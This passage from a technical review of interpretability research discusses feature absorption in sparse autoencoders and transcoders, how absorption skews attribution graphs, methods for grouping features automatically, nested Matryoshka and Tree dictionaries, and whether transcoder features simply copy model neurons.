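| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 45.1 | not tested | 46.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 32.0 | 48.8 | 40.8 |

The averages for the two larger models are nearly equal, but the scores vary widely between layers. At layer 0 of Llama, the SAE scored 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7, while at layer 14 they scored 0.1 and 52.0. Many individual scores also have a reported spread of around 20 points. The Pythia row, where transcoders look worse, is the least reliable. Karvonen and colleagues found that metrics based on known concepts behaved very differently on Pythia-160M than on Gemma-2-2B, probably because such a small model represents concepts like spelling weakly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for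 Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reduces this problem in its own absorption tests by scoring only letters whose probe has an F1 above 0.6.

Paulo and colleagues had no reason to expect less absorption in transcoders, because a transcoder changes what the network has to predict but keeps the pressure for sparsity that causes absorption.

By contrast, Shabalin, who also worked on the 2025 comparison, and Piotrowski more recently report that splitting and absorption don't appear in their transcoders by default, though certain changes to training can induce them. They say this in a single sentence while discussing related work, so it is weaker evidence than a dedicated measurement would be. The flat start of the tanh penalty might help explain why some of their transcoders don't show these problems, but it can't explain the others, which use a TopK rule similar to the one that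 produced absorption in the toy model.

Both results concern transcoders trained on one layer at a time. The amount of absorption in Anthropic's much larger cross-layer dictionaries is still unknown.

### How absorption changes a circuit

Suppose a later feature, "say S", reads the direction g1 with weight 1. On "short", the general feature has activation 1 − δ and connecting weight 1, so its edge is 1 − δ. The "short" feature has activation 1 and connecting weight δ, so its edge is δ. On another S-word, such as "sand", only the general feature contributes, if "sand" has no absorbing feature of its own.

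| Word | Edge from "starts with S" | Edge from "short" | Total input to "say S" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "short", δ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "short", δ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "short", δ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two features' total attribution is always correct, but absorption shifts attribution from the general feature to the narrow one. In this example, the model does the same thing for "sand" and "short", but with full absorption their graphs differ. The graph for "sand" shows the model detecting an initial S and then outputting it. The graph for "short" shows a path from that particular word to the letter, as if the model had memorized the word's spelling.

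The analyst can't see this problem in the graph. The reconstruction is perfect, so no error node reveals it, and the general feature is inactive, so it doesn't appear.

Ablation experiments can reinforce the mistake because their results agree with the graph. Removing the "starts with S" feature on "sand" cuts the input to "say S" from 1 to 0. On "short", removing it cuts the input only to δ, which under full absorption means no effect, and the analyst may conclude that the model doesn't use the concept for this word. Removing the "short" feature does stop the model from saying S, but it also removes all the other information about the word that the feature adds.

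Chanin and colleagues saw similarly uneven effects when they tried to change the model's answers. They set the feature for a word's actual first letter to zero and raised the feature for another letter to its usual level. This often worked with the best SAEs at layers 7 to 9, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since setting an already inactive feature to zero has no effect, although other faults in the features could contribute.

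Ameisen and colleagues illustrate absorption with a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. An analyst who saw it fire on Chicago, Houston and Denver would probably label it "U.S. cities". If the feature were then missing from the graph for a prompt about New York, the fact that New York is an American city could still reach later features through the "New York" feature, but the analyst might conclude that the model wasn't using that fact. Suppressing the "U.S. cities" feature to test its role would also give misleading results for New York and Los Angeles, which are probably the two cities that come up most often.

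Deleting one direction from a narrow feature, the test that exposed feature 1085, requires a probe for the general concept, so the analyst must already suspect what is missing. Comparing related prompts requires less prior knowledge. Ameisen and colleagues used pairs of prompts to find features that other features had suppressed, looking for any that were active on at least one prompt of the pair. The same comparison between "sand" and "short" would show that "starts with S" is inactive on "short". The analyst would still need to determine whether the gap is in the dictionary or in the model itself.

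## Grouping features automatically, training nested dictionaries, or using neurons

To get units at a more useful level of detail, researchers have tried grouping features after training, training the dictionary to work at several levels at once, and tracing circuits through the model's own neurons instead of learned features.

### Grouping features after training

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. Three recent methods group features automatically, each using different information about them.

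Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group features by their role in a set of prompts. They give each feature an "attribution profile" made of two lists of numbers. For a feature with activation a, the entries are

- input attribution from token i: x_i · ∂a/∂x_i
- output contribution to candidate word j: a · ∂logit_j/∂a

The first list contains estimates of how much each prompt token contributed to the feature's activation. The second contains estimates of how far the feature raises or lowers the score of each likely next word. To compare two features, the method takes the cosine similarity of their input lists (p) and of their output lists (q), sets any negative similarity to zero, and combines the two as 2pq/(p + q). With p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, the result is 0.53. If the features push the output in opposite directions, q is zero, so the result is zero even if their inputs are similar.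 The method averages these scores over the prompts in which both features appear. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the features into groups, but a person has to choose the number of groups.

Arora and colleagues tested this on MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, not on transcoder features, using questions about state capitals. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs with k-means, a simpler clustering method. Switching off a group labeled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, but switching off most other groups had little effect.

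The method can fail to group split features. It assigns a similarity of zero to any two features that never appear in the same graph, and many split features never do. The clustering can still join them if both are similar to some third feature, but this is not guaranteed.

Birardi and Paulo (2026) avoid part of this problem in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* by running the features on extra prompts. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original one, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then assign each feature a role according to where it fires. If a feature peaks on "Texas" every time, the rules label it a detector for that word. If a feature in layer 7 or later peaks on words like "is", just before "Austin", they label it "say Austin". Features with the same role and name form a group.

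Birardi and Paulo applied the rules to a public cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups. A published human annotation of the same prompt has 21 features in five groups. To compare the two, they suppressed the groups for another state and amplified those for Texas, then checked whether the model's answer changed to Austin. It did for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. Amplifying the most influential features regardless of group changed the answer for 6 states, and amplifying random features never did.

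Across all pairs of states, such swaps succeeded 72.8% of the time, against 0.7% for random features. For questions about painters, they succeeded only 18.9% of the time. These figures count the best of several combinations of groups and strengths for each pair, although the random features were chosen through a similar search. Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds in their rules on pilot examples and did not measure how much the groups depend on those thresholds.

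Patel and colleagues use the simplest procedure. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini writes a description of each feature from five example texts and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups. Its instructions are to match the breadth of the groups to the prompt being traced. In a graph about Dallas, for instance, neighboring Southern states might share one group while Texas keeps its own. This is close to what an analyst wants, since the right breadth depends on the question.

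The procedure found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about state and national capitals. Per graph, it grouped 26.8 of about 45 transcoder features (60.2%) and 32.1 of about 148 neurons (21.6%). The difference in percentages is less informative because the neuron graphs were larger. Patel and colleagues chose the larger number of neurons so that the grouped totals would be comparable.

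The grouping had a more serious weakness on arithmetic. On about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of 1,885 groups had descriptions that named an arithmetic mechanism. Most descriptions named a digit or symbol in the prompt. Yet in a sample of 20 of the graphs for these prompts, a language model given a group's description could pick a member of the group from ten candidates 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. So a group can be coherent and easy to describe but still be at the wrong level to explain the calculation.

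### Grouping and absorption

Absorption is harder to undo by grouping than splitting is. Suppose an analyst groups the "short" feature with the "starts with S" feature it has absorbed. The group's total input to "say S" is then the same on "short" as on "sand", so that edge is right. But the group's other edges become misleading because they include everything else the "short" feature does, such as its effect on later features about length.

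None of the three methods is likely to form that group. In *ADAG*, a fully absorbed "starts with S" feature never appears alongside the "short" feature, so their similarity is zero. Probe prompting would find that the narrow feature peaks on "short" and name it after that word. The annotation procedure uses texts in which the narrow feature fires, and these would all contain "short". Its instructions also forbid groups for word beginnings because they describe the shape of a token, so it would probably leave "starts with S" ungrouped in a spelling task.

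A better repair would divide the "short" feature's decoder direction into an S part and a remainder, and credit each separately. One way to look for such parts is with meta-SAEs, which are small SAEs trained on the decoder directions of a larger SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used them and found that many supposedly basic features break down into more general ones. For example, a feature for Einstein contained parts for "scientist" and "Germany". Meta-SAEs may not expose absorption, though, because the S direction was only a small part of the "short" feature's decoder in Gemma-2-2B, and a sparse decomposition could easily leave it out.

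### Nested dictionaries

The second approach tries to prevent absorption during training. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The features have a fixed order, and training requires the first m₁ features to reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary:

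loss = Σ_k ‖x − x̂(first m_k features)‖² + sparsity penalty

For a transcoder, the error term uses the MLP's output instead of x. General features tend to end up in the smallest set because they are useful on the most inputs.

The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. Let the smallest set contain only "starts with S", with direction f1, and let the full dictionary add "short", with direction f2. On the word "short" the input is f1 + f2. If δ is again the degree of absorption, the general feature alone produces (1 − δ)f1, which has a squared error of 1 + δ². The full dictionary has no error for any δ. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the activations, counted once, the loss on this word is

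1 + δ² + λ(2 − δ)

which is lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the general feature gives up a tenth of its activation. An ordinary SAE's loss has no δ² term, so full absorption would be cheapest. The result doesn't depend on how common the word is, because both the extra error and the saving occur only when "short" appears.

This protection works only if the narrow feature lies outside a set that contains the general one, and some absorption remains even in that idealized case. The smallest set is also a narrow dictionary, which makes it prone to feature hedging.

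Bussmann and colleagues reported less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in ordinary SAEs, but slightly worse reconstruction. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) also found less absorption and splitting in Matryoshka SAEs than in a plain TopK SAE, using 24,000 features on the small model GPT-2.

Cao and colleagues' own design, the Tree SAE, builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns each narrow feature a parent and sets the narrow feature to zero whenever the parent is inactive. This prevents a narrow feature from fully absorbing its assigned parent, though the parent could still fire very weakly. Training reassigns unused features to new parents from time to time. The Tree SAE roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and reconstructed activations better, but it left many features permanently inactive.

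Cao and colleagues also found that two features firing together is poor evidence of a hierarchy. A feature for words like "today" and "morning" fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a test based only on joint firing classified a political feature as its child. They therefore also require both features' decoder directions to align with the child concept, as estimated by a linear probe. Some pairs in their trees still fail this alignment test.

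### Do the learned hierarchies hold up?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six SAE designs on image data from three vision encoders. Even plain SAEs learned features that formed sensible families, but most hierarchies had only about two levels. In one design with an explicit tree, child features were usually no more specific than their parents.

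Matryoshka training reduced cases in which the parent was inactive, but a "soft" form of absorption remained. When parent and child were both active, the parent tended to be weaker when the child was stronger, much as in partial absorption. This is not always a fault, because, as Grandien and colleagues point out, a model given an image of an egg may reasonably have higher confidence in "egg" than in "chicken". The results are for images and SAEs, so they are only suggestive about transcoders in language models.

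Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 collection includes Matryoshka transcoders for the Gemma 3 language models, and Shabalin and Piotrowski used that collection to build attribution graphs. Across four model sizes, a median of 49% to 62% of the influence from prompt to output passed through features rather than error nodes. But they built the graphs to study something else and had no version of the same transcoders trained without nesting for comparison, so the graphs can't show whether nested training gives circuits more complete general features.

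In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders on Qwen 3 4B, one with a Matryoshka loss and one without, and looked for a feature that detects each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they chose the most predictive feature and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. It did for 21.7% of pairs with the Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% with the plain one. Nested training therefore didn't come at the expense of narrow features here, but the test doesn't show whether it improved the general ones.

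### Transcoder features that copy neurons

The third approach uses the model's own neurons instead of a trained dictionary, so there is no dictionary size to choose and no splitting caused by a larger one. The usual objection is that neurons respond to too many unrelated things, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close to single neurons.

A "neuron feature" is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same direction as one neuron's input and output weights (a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7). A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate units. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9% of a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder but 63.8% of its activations. In attribution graphs for eight of the nine transcoders tested, they made up at least 40% of the feature nodes in the last third of the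 layers. For the ninth, they made up about 38%. Neuron features are usually narrower than the neurons they resemble. At one layer, the typical one fired about a third as often as its neuron.

To find out which features depend on chance in training, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with a similar encoder and decoder. The results below are from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The share of the dictionary is calculated from the first two columns.

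| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Share of dictionary | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9.8k | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65k | 13.0k | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128k | 16.5k | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256k | 20.4k | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1M | 22.0k | 2% | 13.7% |

The largest dictionary has about 32 times as many features as the smallest but only 2.2 times as many recurring ones. Its number of recurring features is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer counting each neuron once for each sign, but only about half of them are neuron features.

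### Do the extra narrow features belong to the model?

When these transcoders are trained a second time, most of the extra features in a large dictionary don't reappear, though they should if they were units of the model's own computation. This suggests that how a general feature splits often depends on the random start. A narrow feature that doesn't reappear can still be meaningful. There may be many equally good ways to divide the contexts in which a model writes "during", and two runs could produce different divisions that both reflect real differences between texts. If so, analysts should put little weight on the boundaries between narrow features.

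The result also depends on how the transcoder is trained. The table covers only TopK transcoders at one layer. Training with JumpReLU and a tanh penalty is closer to Anthropic's recipe, and it gave 67,000 recurring features in a dictionary of 262,000, compared with 21,000 for TopK at the same size. Only 13,000 features in the JumpReLU dictionary were neuron features, so most of its recurring features must be something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what they are. We therefore can't assume that most narrow features in Anthropic's graphs are accidents of training.

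A separate test measured how closely the features' response to small input changes matches the MLP's. Neuron features alone reached a similarity of about 0.3, as did the whole transcoder, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. A similarity of 0.3 is still low, so even the neuron features capture the layer's local behavior only roughly.

Evidence from addition in Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked out 87 features that write to the part of the activation space used for sums. Removing the 63 most neuron-like features lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, and removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They regard those 24 as artifacts, but removing all 87 together lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 may act as a backup for the 63.

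### What transcoders add

Neurons did surprisingly well as replacements for transcoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction to their output. This kept the model's next-word predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, but reconstructed each layer less accurately. The comparison somewhat favors neurons, because training rewarded the correction for matching the model's predictions, and the transcoders had no such correction.

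Individual neurons don't represent fine concepts well. In the word-pair test on Gemma 3 4B, the chosen transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right pair 75.6% of the time, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. A classifier could still detect the pairs very accurately from neuron activations, so the neurons carry the information collectively, but no single neuron represents "social security". An analyst studying such a phrase would have to combine several neurons.

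Sometimes a neuron is too broad, and a narrower feature corrects this. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colors in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders combined these and a few other neurons into features that fired strongly only on "red". The Gemma Scope 2 transcoder instead had a feature that responded to both "red" and "transparent", as the first neuron did.

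The case for using transcoders instead of neurons is strongest in early layers, where at most a third of the feature nodes resemble single neurons. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope 2 graphs also accounted for more of the influence on the output than neuron graphs did. Shabalin and Piotrowski's own TopK transcoders did not have this advantage, so it depends on how the transcoders are trained.
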